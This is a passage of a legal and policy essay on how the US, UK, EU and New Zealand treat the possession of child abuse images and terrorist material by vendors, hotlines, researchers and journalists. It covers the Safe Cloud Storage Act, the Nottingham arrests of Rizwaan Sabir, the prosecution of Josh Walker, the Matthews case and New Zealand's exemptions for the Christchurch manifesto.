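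A person can make all these arguments only after being charged, when their employer may already have suspended them. Under the new-facts rule, an assurance would rightly not protect an analyst who turned out to be keeping a private collection.

### Protection by statute in the United States and Europe

NCMEC's statutory immunity covers the organisation and its staff. But NCMEC needs companies to store its files, and a company that knowingly stores abuse images may be committing a crime. The REPORT Act of 2024 gave NCMEC's contractors limited protection for storing and transferring the images, as Senator Blackburn's office explained in *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate*.

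Police forces had the same problem with cloud storage. Congress addressed it in the Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the president signed on 2 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026). The version the Senate passed on 20 May, the U.S. Congress' *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, bars criminal charges and civil claims against an "approved vendor" for storing and processing abuse images for police or prosecutors. It also covers sexual deepfakes of identifiable children.

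In return, the vendor must:

- encrypt the files and follow federal cybersecurity standards;
- open them only with the agency's consent, and only for technical work;
- let as few employees as possible have access, and keep a list of those who do;
- keep the files in the United States unless the agency agrees to a transfer for an investigation;
- pass an outside security audit every year, and promptly fix any problems it finds.

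The vendor loses its immunity if it acts maliciously, recklessly or even negligently, whereas NCMEC keeps its own immunity in cases of ordinary negligence. If a firm carelessly left a server open, a victim whose pictures leaked could therefore sue it. Prosecutors could in principle also charge the firm with possession, since it knew what it was storing. And because a vendor must comply with the security rules to count as approved, a firm that breaks them may lose its protection even if nothing leaks.

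The Senate's version also covers what happens if a police department stops paying the vendor that stores its files. A vendor could delete ordinary data or send it back, but deleting abuse images could destroy evidence, and keeping them without a contract could expose the vendor to legal liability. The vendor must therefore notify the Justice Department or the state attorney general within 30 days and preserve the files until another agency lawfully takes them. The British memorandum does not specify what should happen to the IWF's images if the charity closes or loses its approval.

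The European Union is moving towards statutory protection too. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish possession "without right", which leaves each country to decide whether a hotline has that right. On 22 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a revised directive (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules*, 2026). The agreement includes a "clear exemption from criminalisation for hotlines where victims call for help", according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*. BILL, a legislative tracker, describes an exception for authorised public-interest organisations.

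These descriptions could have different consequences. A helpline for victims may rarely need to copy images, while a body like the IWF copies them constantly, so an exception for authorised organisations would suit the IWF better. The June agreement was provisional, so Parliament and the Council must formally adopt the directive before it becomes law. Member states must then amend their own criminal codes.

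Statutory protection is more secure than a memorandum, and legislators have to debate it in public. However, American immunity also removes most of a victim's right to sue, which the British memorandum does not affect. A memorandum is also easier to update, because police and prosecutors can approve a new use of the images, such as training classifiers, without waiting for Parliament. The best arrangement for a permanent hotline would probably be a statute that names the body and protects its core work, plus a published agreement on the details.

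### Who checks the people with permission

*The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the word "approved" in the American law is misleading, because no federal official certifies vendors. A company qualifies by signing a contract with a police or prosecuting agency and meeting the security rules. Under the Senate's version, it must also notify the Justice Department within 30 days of signing. A small police department with no security specialists could therefore extend the immunity to a new company.

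Supporters can reply that police need modern storage to cope with the amount of evidence, and that a federal licensing scheme would delay investigations. Rep. Laurel Lee's office, in *Rep. Laurel Lee’s Safe Cloud Storage Act Advances* (2026), presented the bill as a way to give investigators secure technology to speed up their work. The annual audit also provides some outside scrutiny. But the Senate's text does not require the vendor to send the results to the Justice Department, so the government may not learn of a weakness until something goes wrong. Requiring vendors to file their audits would fix much of this and add little burden.

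In Britain, the concern is that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a private charity, assesses for the police whether images are illegal while being funded by the companies whose services it monitors. Those companies act on its decisions, usually without a court having seen the image. In December 2008 the IWF put a Wikipedia page on its blocking list because the page showed a 1976 rock album cover with a picture of a naked girl. Several internet providers blocked the page in a way that also stopped many British users from editing Wikipedia. The IWF reversed its decision within days.

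The IWF's defenders can point out that this case became famous partly because it was unusual, and that most of the images the charity deals with are not borderline. Police and prosecutors keep their own responsibilities, and a court still decides whether anyone is guilty. In 2013 Ken Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, reviewed the IWF's compliance with human rights law and recommended that a retired judge take part in its inspections and decide disputed appeals. Because the industry funds the IWF, companies rather than taxpayers pay to clean up their services. These are reasonable defences of how the IWF handles the removal of images, but they apply less to its own collection, because someone who complains about a blocked page is not checking how the charity stores its files or whether it deletes them on time.

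Britain also relies heavily on this one organisation. The IWF grades images, supplies hashes to companies, trains their staff and builds classifiers. It now also advises the regulator and is a likely candidate to test AI models under the 2026 Act. If it wrongly grades a picture as illegal, every company that uses the resulting hash may block that picture. If the IWF lost its funding or suffered a serious security breach, no other organisation outside law enforcement could immediately take over its work on the police database.

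Keeping the work in one place avoids creating more targets for thieves and exposing the victims to more viewers. A single specialist body can also afford proper security and psychological support for its staff. These are good reasons to have few holders, but they do not justify having only one. Researchers outside the IWF and the police cannot readily test the charity's classifiers on real images or check a sample of its gradings, so the public has to take their accuracy largely on trust. The police could give a university team written authority to do those checks on the IWF's premises, without creating another collection.

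## Terrorist manuals, the Nottingham arrests and the defence of reasonable excuse

British law treats a researcher who holds a bomb-making manual far more generously than one who holds a child abuse image. Defendants can plead research whether they downloaded a manual or only kept one, and they do not have to prove it to the jury. Since 2019 the statute has listed academic research as a reasonable excuse. But the defence helps only people who are charged. In 2008 police held a master's student at the University of Nottingham for six days over a manual he wanted for his studies, and prosecutors never charged him.

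### What sections 57 and 58 forbid

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew they had the document and knew what kind of information was in it, but need not prove that they meant to help a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defence.

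Under section 57, the prosecution must prove that the defendant had an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose, and the defendant can answer that they had no such purpose, according to Mental Health Law Online's report of *R v G; R v J*. An article can be a document. Jo Glanville, writing for Index on Censorship in 2008, described the section 57 convictions of three people who had manuals on weapons, explosives and poisons. They did not seem to have a plot, but in online conversations the dominant member of the group wrote of spreading fear and recruiting others. A researcher who has a manual and no such conversations is at greater risk under section 58, where having the document is enough to require an explanation.

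As worded, both defences require the defendant to "prove" them, but section 118 reduces this to an evidential burden. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Three months before the Nottingham arrests, the Court of Appeal interpreted the section 58 defence very broadly in *K v R* (2008). Prosecutors had charged K with possessing a CD-ROM of the "Al Qaeda training manual" and two religious and political tracts. The court held that section 58 covers only documents that would give a terrorist practical help, not mere propaganda. The prosecutor had argued that even a London street atlas would count if its owner planned to give it to a terrorist. The judges disagreed, holding that the information itself must by its nature call for an explanation. They also held that any purpose other than assisting terrorism, even an unlawful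 one, could be a reasonable excuse. In May 2008, that defence would have covered a student who wanted a manual for his thesis.

### The arrests at Nottingham

In January 2008 Rizwaan Sabir, a 22-year-old master's student in politics, sent three documents to his friend Hicham Yezza, an administrator in another department who had an office printer. Two were articles from *Foreign Affairs* and the *Middle East Policy Council Journal*. The third was an edited copy of the "Al Qaeda Training Manual", which the US Department of Justice had published online. In Newman's *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law* (2008), Sabir said he wanted primary sources for a planned PhD on radical Islamic groups.

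The most detailed account of what followed is Rod Thornton's *Radicalisation at universities or radicalisation by universities* (2011). Thornton taught courses on terrorism in Sabir's department and was responsible for the welfare of its postgraduates. He drew on internal documents that the university released under freedom of information law. But he wrote openly as Sabir's defender and was himself in a dispute with the university.

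According to Thornton, colleagues found the documents on Yezza's computer on Monday 12 May, while Yezza was away. They told the registrar, a senior administrator, who decided to notify the police. Local officers brought in a counter-terrorism unit from the West Midlands. On Wednesday morning Sabir found a security guard outside Yezza's office, and texted and phoned his friend to ask if he was all right. Plainclothes officers arrested Sabir soon afterwards, and arrested Yezza when he came in to find out what was happening.

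The police held both men for 48 hours and then obtained a warrant to hold them longer, according to Sabir's lawyer, Tayab Ali, in Times Higher Education's *Research into Islamic terrorism led to police response* (2008). The police kept Sabir's family out of their home for a day while searching it, and took library books, journal articles and course handouts. On 20 May the police released both men without charge.

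The university said it had called the police out of "reasonable anxiety and concern", because a clerical worker had no good reason to have such a manual. Its spokesman told Times Higher Education that the manual was "not legitimate research material". The registrar described the investigation as thorough and sensitively handled. An administrator who finds a document with that title on an absent colleague's computer has some reason to worry. But Thornton points out that the registrar's written statements mention no internet search or request for expert advice, and that the statement to the police covered all three documents, including the two journal articles. Sabir's personal tutor, Bettina Rentz, complained that nobody had tried to speak to him or his tutors before the police went in.

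The most important question was whether Sabir needed the manual, and a tutor could have answered it. Students could order a fuller version through the university library, and Thornton names a textbook that refers readers to the Justice Department's copy. Sabir's master's and PhD proposals supported his choice of subject, but Thornton concedes that neither listed the manual in its bibliography.

The accounts also conflict over whether Sabir obstructed the police. The university's spokesman said the university understood that he had been "impeding the investigation". Thornton replies that there were no uniformed officers or marked cars nearby, and that Sabir learned of the police only when they arrested him. But Newman, who spoke to Sabir that month, reported that he texted Yezza after hearing that police were outside the office. A text to a friend is not necessarily obstruction, but her report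 weakens Thornton's version.

The accounts also disagree on less important points. The university said it had tried to reach Yezza before calling the police, but both men disputed this, according to a *Guardian* report reproduced in Islamophobia Watch's *Rizwaan Sabir wins compensation from police* (2011). Three Nottingham academics wrote in Times Higher Education's *The Nottingham Two and the War on Terror* (2008) that staff had found a printed copy of the manual, whereas Thornton says Yezza printed only one of the journal articles. Reports of the manual's length range from 140 to 1,500 pages. Thornton's figure of 145 is more plausible than 1,500, since the fuller book edition has 174.

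Sabir had a strong legal excuse from the start, but it could not prevent his arrest, because section 58 gives the defence to "a person charged", whereas police need only reasonable suspicion to arrest someone. They had also detained him on suspicion of involvement in the "commission, preparation or instigation" of terrorism, according to Buaras (2012), in *Police admit fabricating terror evidence against innocent Muslim student*. That suspicion covers much more than possessing a document. Officers who fear an attack will want to examine a suspect's phone and computer whatever he tells them about his thesis.

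### The consequences for Sabir, Yezza and Thornton

Officers immediately rearrested Yezza, an Algerian who had lived in Nottingham for about thirteen years, over his immigration status. Having a good reason for holding the manual could not help him with immigration matters. The authorities booked him on a flight to Algeria. A legal challenge stopped the deportation, and he left detention on 15 June after a campaign by his supporters, as Peace News reported. Prosecutors accused him of falsely claiming to have a valid stamp in his passport. He pleaded not guilty, and the court gave him bail, according to Times Higher Education's *University of Nottingham* (2008).

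Sabir sued Nottinghamshire Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of race relations and human rights law. In September 2011, days before the trial, the force paid him £20,000 and agreed to cover his legal costs. It told Times Higher Education that it admitted no liability, that the arrest and detention had been "perfectly legal, proportionate and necessary", and that settling was a sensible way to limit costs (*Police pay £20k to Nottingham student arrested over terror manual*, 2011). Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the arrest was lawful.

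The force did apologise for stopping and searching Sabir in February 2010, which it said officers had done because of a mistaken belief. Sabir said its records wrongly described him as a convicted terrorist and this had led to numerous stops. The force agreed to amend some of the records to make them clearer. Even if the arrest was lawful, its effects on Sabir lasted for years after the police dropped the case.

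Thornton presented his paper at an academic conference in April 2011. In it he named colleagues and accused senior managers of discrimination and of breaking the law. He also wrote that the university had already given him a formal written warning for raising his concerns. The university suspended him after he criticised its handling of the case, according to *Rizwaan Sabir*, a post on the blog Harry's Place. He left the following year.

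Thornton's complaints about the police had more success. Officers had interviewed him on 16 May 2008, while Sabir was in custody. Notes from a senior officers' meeting the next day recorded Thornton as saying that the manual was a "tactical document" with no relevance to Sabir's research. An internal inquiry by West Midlands Police found in 2012 that officers had "made up" what he said about the manual. It upheld five of his eight complaints but found no case for misconduct proceedings, as reported in BBC News' *Rizwaan Sabir arrest notes 'made up'*. Thornton took the matter to the national police complaints body.

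The invented comment concerned Sabir's purpose, which a research excuse would depend on. Someone in a cell cannot see or correct what officers write about their purpose. At a trial, Sabir's lawyers could have called Thornton as a witness and asked him what he had actually said.

### An excuse has to be reasonable

In March 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the broad reading of the defence that had applied when police arrested Sabir. One of the two cases it decided together involved G, a prisoner with schizophrenia who had collected terrorist information to "wind up" prison officers who he said were provoking him. The Lords held that neither his motive nor his illness could be a reasonable excuse. They reasoned that a plan to rob a bank might explain why someone had an explosives manual, but could not make having it reasonable.

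J had a large collection of extremist and military material on his laptop, phone and disks. He pleaded guilty to four section 58 charges, withdrew his pleas when the Court of Appeal widened the defence, and pleaded guilty again after the Lords narrowed it, according to *R v G; R v J*, an account by 5KBW, the prosecuting barristers' chambers.

The narrower test still allowed research as an excuse. In *AY, R. v* (2010), prosecutors argued before the Court of Appeal that a defendant's purpose should not count towards a reasonable excuse under section 58 at all. The judges answered with examples of people who would have to describe their purpose to explain their excuse. One was a genuine research student, sponsored by the think tank Chatham House, who wanted the documents for a thesis on guerrilla warfare. Another was a bomb disposal expert preparing to teach soldiers how to make devices safe.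 A trial judge must leave such an excuse to the jury unless no reasonable jury could accept it.

Under this test the prosecution can defeat a research excuse by proving that the defendant was not doing research, or by persuading the jury that the research did not make it reasonable to have the document. The court added that the more dangerous the information, the harder it will usually be to excuse possessing it. It also pointed out that the charge concerns possession on the day of the arrest. A scholar who finished a book three years ago and still has the manuals needs a reason for having kept them.

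One senior officer thought that Sabir would have been prosecuted under the 2009 ruling. In August 2011 Matt Sawers, who had run the West Midlands counter-terrorism unit, told a researcher that prosecutors had not charged Sabir because other cases had left section 58 uncertain. If the same thing happened again, Sawers said, "charges would be brought". Buaras obtained the record of the meeting. The remark is troubling evidence of how one commander saw the case, but his prediction is doubtful. Terrorism charges need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and the Court of Appeal had used a research student to illustrate the defence a year earlier.

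### The student who forgot to burn a book

The trial of Josh Walker shows that prosecutors were nevertheless willing to charge a student who had an academic explanation. Walker was studying international politics at Aberystwyth University in 2015 when he helped to organise a role-playing game about a terrorist attack. He wanted to know what weapons the terrorist team could plausibly use, so he used a library computer account to print part of the *Anarchist Cookbook*, an American book from 1971 that contains bomb recipes and advice on credit card fraud. The players burned their papers on a beach barbecue afterwards, but Walker had been drinking and smoking cannabis, and he forgot to burn the printout.

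In 2016 Walker went to Syria and spent about six months with a Kurdish militia fighting Islamic State. Police arrested him at the airport when he came home that December. They searched his room in Aberystwyth and found the printout in a drawer under the bed. They did not charge him for fighting, but ten months later he stood trial in Birmingham on a single section 58 charge, facing up to ten years in prison.

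Walker's barrister, Joel Bennathan, asked the judge to stop the case as an abuse of process and a breach of Walker's right to receive information, and argued that the Director should never have consented to it. The judge refused. In *Is your library criminal*, Bennathan (2017) recalls that Jack Straw, the minister who took the Act through the House of Commons, told MPs in 1999 that prosecutors and courts would prevent far-fetched cases. A defendant cannot enforce a minister's prediction about how others will use their discretion.

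The prosecution accepted that Walker was not planning an attack. It argued that a "radicalized" person might find his copy and use it (The Intercept, *How the U.K. Prosecuted a Student on Terrorism Charges*, 2017). That risk was small, since anyone could buy the book on Amazon. A government explosives expert testified that the instructions were credible but that much of the information was also in other books and academic literature. After 25 years in the field, she could not name a terrorist case involving the book.

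Walker's excuses were that he had needed the book for the game and had then forgotten he had it. Three other players supported his account. The game was a reason to print the book but not to keep it for eighteen months, and the prosecutor pressed him on this, suggesting he had kept it out of curiosity. The jury acquitted him after about an hour.

Bennathan takes the verdict to mean that a student who owns a book and intends no harm has a reasonable excuse. It may not show that, because juries give no reasons and this one may have believed that Walker forgot about the book. An acquittal also does not bind the next jury. Once the case began, it went as well as it could have for Walker, but he still spent months under the threat of a prison sentence.

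A second jury acquitted Daniel Creagh in March 2018 over a version of the same book on his phone. Creagh said he thought he had only read it and did not realise he had downloaded it. In *R v Daniel Creagh*, Max Hill (2018), the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, reviewed the case and found nothing wrong with section 58. He noted that defendants who lack a terrorist purpose have the reasonable excuse defence, and that juries apply it. He also said that prosecutors generally bring section 58 charges alongside others, and should bring them alone only where there is a clear case for a trial.

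One reason to keep an offence that does not require proof of a plot is that police may find a manual long before they can tell what its owner means to do with it. Another is that some readers of these texts have acted on them, as the analyst Raffaello Pantucci says in Middle East Eye's *'Anarchist Cookbook' acquittal turns spotlight on 'draconian' UK terror law*. In 2017 a court sentenced Roger Smith to two years for having the *Anarchist Cookbook*, to be served alongside sentences for explosives offences. But Smith's case weakens the argument for prosecuting Walker, because the explosives set Smith apart from a curious student.

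### The 2019 amendment

An amendment to section 58, in force since 12 April 2019, raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen and made it an offence to view a relevant document over the internet, even without saving it. Creagh's account of what he did with the book would therefore no longer take him outside the offence. If he read it online and knew what it was, he would need a reasonable excuse.

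In return, Parliament listed some reasonable excuses. Someone has one if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document was likely to contain such information, or if they acted for the purposes of "academic research" or work as a journalist. The list is not exhaustive, so a bomb disposal instructor can still rely on the general defence of reasonable excuse.

The change strengthens the legal protection of genuine academics. Before it, a jury could believe that a defendant was doing research and still decide that having the manual was unreasonable. Read naturally, the new wording means the prosecution must prove that the defendant was not doing research. It also does not require that the researcher had no alternative to the document, which is the test English judges apply to abuse images. The difference makes sense, because reading a bomb manual does not violate a victim's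 privacy as viewing an abuse image does.

The section does not define academic research. A PhD student writing about al-Qaeda is plainly covered, but Walker's game is a harder case, because he was helping students learn, not investigating a question of his own. An analyst at a security company might do more rigorous work than either and still not be an academic. Anyone not covered would still have to persuade a jury that their excuse was reasonable.

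The university relied on the fact that Yezza was neither an academic nor a student. The amendment, however, refers to the purpose of the possession, not the holder's job. An administrator who stores a file so that a student can have it printed for a thesis arguably possesses it for the purposes of academic research. But he would depend on the student to confirm his account, and in Nottingham the police had arrested the student as well.

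### Keeping the files on a university server

Universities can record a researcher's purpose before anyone becomes suspicious, which the statute cannot do. Universities UK, which represents the heads of British universities, first published guidance on security-sensitive research in 2012 and revised it in 2019. The guidance recommends that researchers declare such projects through ethics review, keep the material on a secure university server rather than on their own computers, and not pass it around. A designated official should be able to tell colleagues or the police quickly whether a suspicious document belongs to a known project.

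This arrangement creates the evidence that Sabir lacked. A dated entry in a register, made by someone with no stake in the outcome, is more convincing than an explanation offered after an arrest. Reynolds (2012), in *Ethical And Legal Issues Surrounding Academic Research Into Online Radicalisation*, went further and recommended telling the police about a project in advance. Reynolds concluded that researchers who do so and follow data protection law can have "reasonable assurance" that they will not face charges. That assurance covers only charges, and it depends on the officers who receive the notice passing it on to those who might make an arrest.

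A register also disadvantages people who are not on it. If a university tells police that all its terrorism research is registered, an undeclared manual looks more suspicious than it otherwise would. Students often follow a footnote to a document they had not planned to read, and they may not update a form first. Registration is also unlikely to suit an undergraduate who needs a source for one essay.

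Ethics review may also miss many established researchers. *Catch 22*, a study based on interviews with 39 researchers of online extremism and terrorism, found that most had not needed ethics approval for their work. VOX-Pol's *Online Extremism and Terrorism Researchers' Security, Safety, and Resilience* reports that only about a third of interviewees had discussed their research with an ethics board, and most of those came away thinking the board's priority was to protect the institution. If British universities follow the same pattern, a register that relies on ethics boards to identify projects would leave out much of the field.

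### Would Sabir be safer today?

If a master's student at a British university downloaded the same manual today and sent it to a friend in another department to print, a colleague of the friend might find it. The 2019 amendment does not make that colleague less likely to be alarmed. Following the storage guidance would have prevented the discovery, but the student had already departed from it by sending the file to a friend.

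The colleague tells a university official, and what happens next depends on local practice. An official who knows the guidance will look for a registered project and then ring the student's supervisor, which may settle the matter the same day. Otherwise, the official may call the police, as Nottingham's registrar did. The student's best protection at this point is a tutor who can be reached quickly and knows what the student is reading.

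If the university calls the police, they can still arrest the student. The amendment should make officers more cautious when they already have solid evidence of research, because they will then find it harder to show reasonable grounds for suspecting a section 58 offence. But they may suspect that the research is a cover, or that the student is involved in planning an attack, and an excuse for having a document does not remove that suspicion. They can also search the student's home and computers. When police arrested Sabir, the law allowed them to hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days with a court's approval. The limit is now 14 days, still more than twice as long as they held him.

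The student is much better off when prosecutors consider a charge. Prosecutors need a realistic prospect of conviction, and they would have to disprove beyond reasonable doubt that the student had the files for research, despite evidence from a supervisor and a thesis proposal. Between 2009 and 2019, such a student also ran the risk that a jury would find genuine research unreasonable. The improvement over Sabir's position is smaller, because in May 2008 any purpose unconnected with terrorism was enough for the defence.

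At a trial, the student would have one of the strongest purpose defences in English law. The friend with the printer would have a reasonable but less certain defence. Both would face a longer maximum sentence if convicted.

Almost all of the improvement since 2008 therefore affects stages that Sabir's case never reached. To protect someone in his position, the law would have to change what police do before an arrest. It could, for example, require them to ask the university about a suspect's research, unless they had grounds to fear an imminent attack or the destruction of evidence. This would take a few hours in most cases. A dishonest student could still use a real course as cover, so police should consider the university's answer without treating it as decisive.

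### Whether researchers stay away

Academics predicted at the time that the arrests would deter people from researching terrorism. Vanessa Pupavac, a lecturer at Nottingham, feared that the university would respond with guidelines that put material out of bounds, and the general secretary of the lecturers' union warned of people "too frightened to research a subject", Newman reported. These warnings are credible, since few students would risk a week in custody for their research, but no count of abandoned projects or changed topics supports them.

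The interviews with 39 researchers cannot supply that count, because they did not include people who avoided the field. They do suggest that the law is only one of several possible deterrents. Nine interviewees had received death threats, and others described online abuse and distress from the material they studied, so researchers would have strong reasons to choose another subject even with a perfect legal exemption.

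## Journalists who obtain banned files

Journalists may want banned files for a story about the police, a reason few academics share. An American appeal court has held that a reporter who trades child abuse images for an article cannot use that purpose as a defence, even if it was genuine. Britain accepts journalism as an excuse for holding a terrorist manual, and New Zealand lets reporters apply for access to a banned manifesto. France's ban on visiting terrorist websites exempted people who inform the public, but the country's Constitutional Council struck down the ban twice in 2017.

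### The reporter in the chat rooms

In 1995 Larry Matthews, a broadcast journalist with more than 25 years' experience and a Peabody Award, made a three-part series about child abuse images on the internet for the Washington radio station WTOP. While researching it, he told the FBI about a woman who had offered her two children for prostitution.

Matthews left WTOP in January 1996 to work freelance. He said he kept investigating to find out whether child prostitution was real and what the police were doing about the trade in images. Between July and December he joined chat rooms and had sexually explicit conversations with people who said they were underage girls, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews* (2000). Many of them were FBI agents, and Matthews said he knew this. The FBI recorded about 160 abuse images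 he had sent or received. He said traders would not talk to him until he sent them pictures to show he was not from the police.

On 17 September Matthews met an FBI agent to discuss his earlier tip, but did not mention that he was trading images. Two days later, according to the indictment, he sent four pictures to a user called "Blonde1024". *Research or Child Pornography?* (Shepard 1999) reports that the user was a federal officer. When agents searched his home that December, they found papers on other subjects but no notes on this one. Matthews said he had given seven or eight pages of notes to a previous lawyer, but he could not produce them.

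A grand jury indicted Matthews on fifteen counts of sending and receiving the images. Prosecutors doubted that he had been working on a story, but also argued that it would make no difference if he had, and asked the judge to keep the jury from hearing about it. Judge Alexander Williams of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland agreed in June 1998 (*United States v. Matthews*). Matthews admitted the trading, so the ruling left him with no defence. He entered a conditional guilty plea to one count of sending and one of receiving, which allowed him to appeal against the ruling.

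Williams sentenced Matthews in March 1999 to 18 months in prison and a $4,000 fine. The Fourth Circuit upheld the ruling in April 2000, and on 2 October the Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *High court won't hear appeal of journalist's conviction*, 2000). Matthews entered prison seven weeks later. National Public Radio, where he had a temporary job, had supported his attempt to raise the defence but did not renew his assignment, according to *Journalist reports to prison to begin sentence for child porn trafficking* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2000).

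### Why the appeal court refused the defence

Matthews argued that anyone who used the images for a legitimate purpose, not only journalists, should be able to explain that purpose to a jury. The Fourth Circuit assumed his account was true when it decided whether the defence existed, so its decision applies to honest reporters as well as people who invent a story after their arrest.

The case depended on *New York v. Ferber*, the 1982 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child abuse images. The justices had accepted that a ban might occasionally cover too much, and gave medical textbooks and *National Geographic* as examples. Matthews took this to mean that an image could be protected if it was used for a good purpose. The appeal court thought the examples concerned pictures that might be made and circulated without harming a child. The pictures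 in his case showed the sexual abuse of young children, and the court held that journalistic value "does nothing to ameliorate" the harm to the children.

Justice John Paul Stevens had gone further in *Ferber*, writing that showing such a film to legislators or research scientists could not be a crime. The appeal court found this view attractive but knew of no precedent for it, and warned of the "mischief" that could follow if a good use made the material lawful.

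Matthews also argued that the offence should require a bad motive. The court replied that the offence required only that he knew what he was sending and receiving. It relied on its earlier decision about a small-town mayor who had sold crack cocaine and said he was investigating drug use at a local shop. Congress had also considered but not adopted a defence for material of serious literary, scientific or educational value. A postal inspector had told Congress that collectors of these images included clergymen, teachers, psychologists and journalists.

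Two trial courts had been more generous to researchers. In 1992 a federal court in Washington state let Ronald Bryant, a psychologist, argue that he had brought images from Thailand to study child prostitution. A New York court let a prison psychiatrist make a similar argument in 1996. The Fourth Circuit disagreed with the New York ruling and declined to follow either decision.

Matthews might not have won under the Washington ruling. One of that court's several reasons for protecting a researcher was that he had not transported the material to satisfy other people. Matthews sent images to people who wanted them, to gain their trust.

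### Whether a reporter needs the images

In *Reporting on Child Pornography*, Calvert and Lyon (2000) made the fullest case against the decision. They argued that the public can learn how much abuse material is online, and how well the police deal with it, only if journalists and academics can investigate for themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union had similarly argued, in a brief supporting Matthews, that without a defence, people would know only what law enforcement was able and willing to tell them.

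Williams agreed that the press cannot rely on the government to reveal its own wrongdoing, and that Congress might never have passed the law if journalists had not exposed the trade. But he could not see how Matthews would uncover police misconduct by sending and receiving the images himself.

The judge suggested other ways to report the story. A journalist could count prosecutions and read the court files, interview victims and convicted offenders, or use the reports of groups that track the images. Anyone who doubted that the images were available online could watch a trial. On appeal, prosecutors added that Matthews could have observed the chat rooms without sending or requesting pictures.

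Calvert and Lyon objected that the judge was telling an experienced reporter how to do his job, which American courts refuse to do in disputes over what a newspaper prints. This objection is weak, because a court must consider the alternatives to assess a claim that someone needed to break the law. A better criticism is that most of the judge's alternatives start with cases the police already know about. A reporter cannot learn from court files how many traders the FBI missed, or from a trial whether officers ignored other reports. Groups that track the images may also work closely with the police, as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children does.

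The New York court had given an example of the kind of research the public could lose. When the Senate drafted earlier legislation, it relied on research by Robin Lloyd, whose book on boy prostitution catalogued more than 260 magazines containing abuse images. The court found it hard to imagine how anyone could now compile such a catalogue without breaking the law.

Even so, Matthews could have learned a good deal by watching. He could have counted offers of images, reported some of the users and checked whether their accounts disappeared. But he would have missed what traders tell only people they trust, and he could not have been sure that the files were what their owners claimed. That uncertainty is a reason for a reporter to open an image, but not to send one to anyone else.

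Calvert and Lyon argue that Matthews would not have harmed the children further, because his article would not have reproduced the pictures. This is a better defence to the charge of receiving than to the charge of sending, because every picture he sent gave another person a copy, whatever he later published. A press defence for abuse images would therefore be easier to justify if it covered a reporter who views a few files to confirm what they are and then reports them, but excluded anyone who passes them on to other traders. Congress could do much of this by extending the existing federal defence for one or two images to cover receiving them.

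### Telling reporters from pretenders

A press defence would also give abusers a cover story. In the 1980s the Justice Department had told Congress that a defence for works of serious value would practically invite people to distribute abuse images inside them. Calvert and Lyon reply that defendants can abuse the insanity defence too, and that courts respond by policing it. They suggest that a jury should consider:

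- whether the defendant meets a legal definition of a journalist;
- whether an editor had commissioned the story, or the defendant had at least proposed it to one;
- whether the defendant had covered the subject before, and what colleagues think of their work;
- how many images the defendant obtained or sent;
- whether the defendant kept notes, transcripts and the names of traders.

The evidence about Matthews is mixed. He had made the WTOP series, and other journalists respected him. He said he had discussed selling the new story, but he had no contract, which is common for a freelancer. He also had no notes from months of work, which he said was because he had not yet found an angle.

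Williams examined Matthews's motive at the sentencing hearing, although no jury did. Matthews asked for a shorter term, arguing that he had traded the images only for a story, and journalists testified that his methods were consistent with his earlier work. Shepard reported that the judge called Matthews "very highly regarded" and saw no evidence of a sexual problem. But Williams ruled that Matthews had not proved, on the balance of probabilities, that journalism was his only purpose. He cited the missing notes, the failure to tell the FBI and Matthews's secretive behaviour.

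The hearing suggests that courts can investigate a claim of journalism much as they investigate other disputes about motive. Williams may still have been wrong, because an honest freelancer with an unfinished story could leave the same evidence as a man using journalism as cover. If the prosecution had needed to disprove Matthews's explanation beyond reasonable doubt, the missing notes might not have been enough.

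British terrorism law does place that burden on the prosecution, and since 2019 it has listed work as a journalist among the reasonable excuses. If Matthews had made a radio series in London about bomb-making manuals and then kept downloading them as a freelancer, the series would have helped him raise the excuse. He would not have needed a current employer, because the wording concerns the purpose of his work.

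### New Zealand's permission scheme

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He broadcast the attack live and published a manifesto called "The Great Replacement". Eight days later the Chief Censor, David Shanks, announced that it was illegal to possess or share the video or the manifesto (Scoop, *Christchurch attack video footage and document has been banned in NZ*, 2019). The media lawyer Price (2019) wrote in *Censor right, but for the wrong reasons* that even having the manifesto on a computer screen was an offence. Journalists, academics and anyone else with a proper interest could apply for an exemption.

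The Classification Office's *Official Information Act request* (2022) lists the exemptions granted between January 2017 and early February 2022. The office approved 63 applications and declined two. Each applicant paid NZ$102.20, which the office keeps even if it declines the application, according to *Applying for an exemption to access a restricted publication*.

The overall approval rate is a poor guide to how reporters fare, because the list includes teachers who wanted to show *Fight Club* to English classes. But 47 of the exemptions covered the manifesto. Even if both refusals also concerned it, about 96% of those applicants succeeded. Twenty-seven of the 47 were for academic research, six for news reporting, two for documentaries, two for books and one for a blog. The other nine were mainly for legal proceedings, challenges to the ban and professional work.

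Most exemptions lasted a year, and the office often extended them. Recipients usually had to keep the file password-protected or locked away, make no further copies, show it to nobody else and delete it when the exemption expired. One broadcaster that also held the video had to name the file "Shooting – do not use" and check its computers for stray copies of the manifesto. Its head of news and chief executive had to approve any use of the material.

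These rules protect the public from careless newsrooms, but they also restrict reporting. A reporter could not send the manifesto to an outside expert unless the expert had permission too. Once the file was gone, the reporter could not consult it if somebody later disputed the story. The first news organisations received permission on 3 April, eleven days after the announcement, a long delay for daily news. Price recounts that Graeme Edgeler, a barrister, thought the ban was too broad and that the censor should have kept the manifesto available to some readers.

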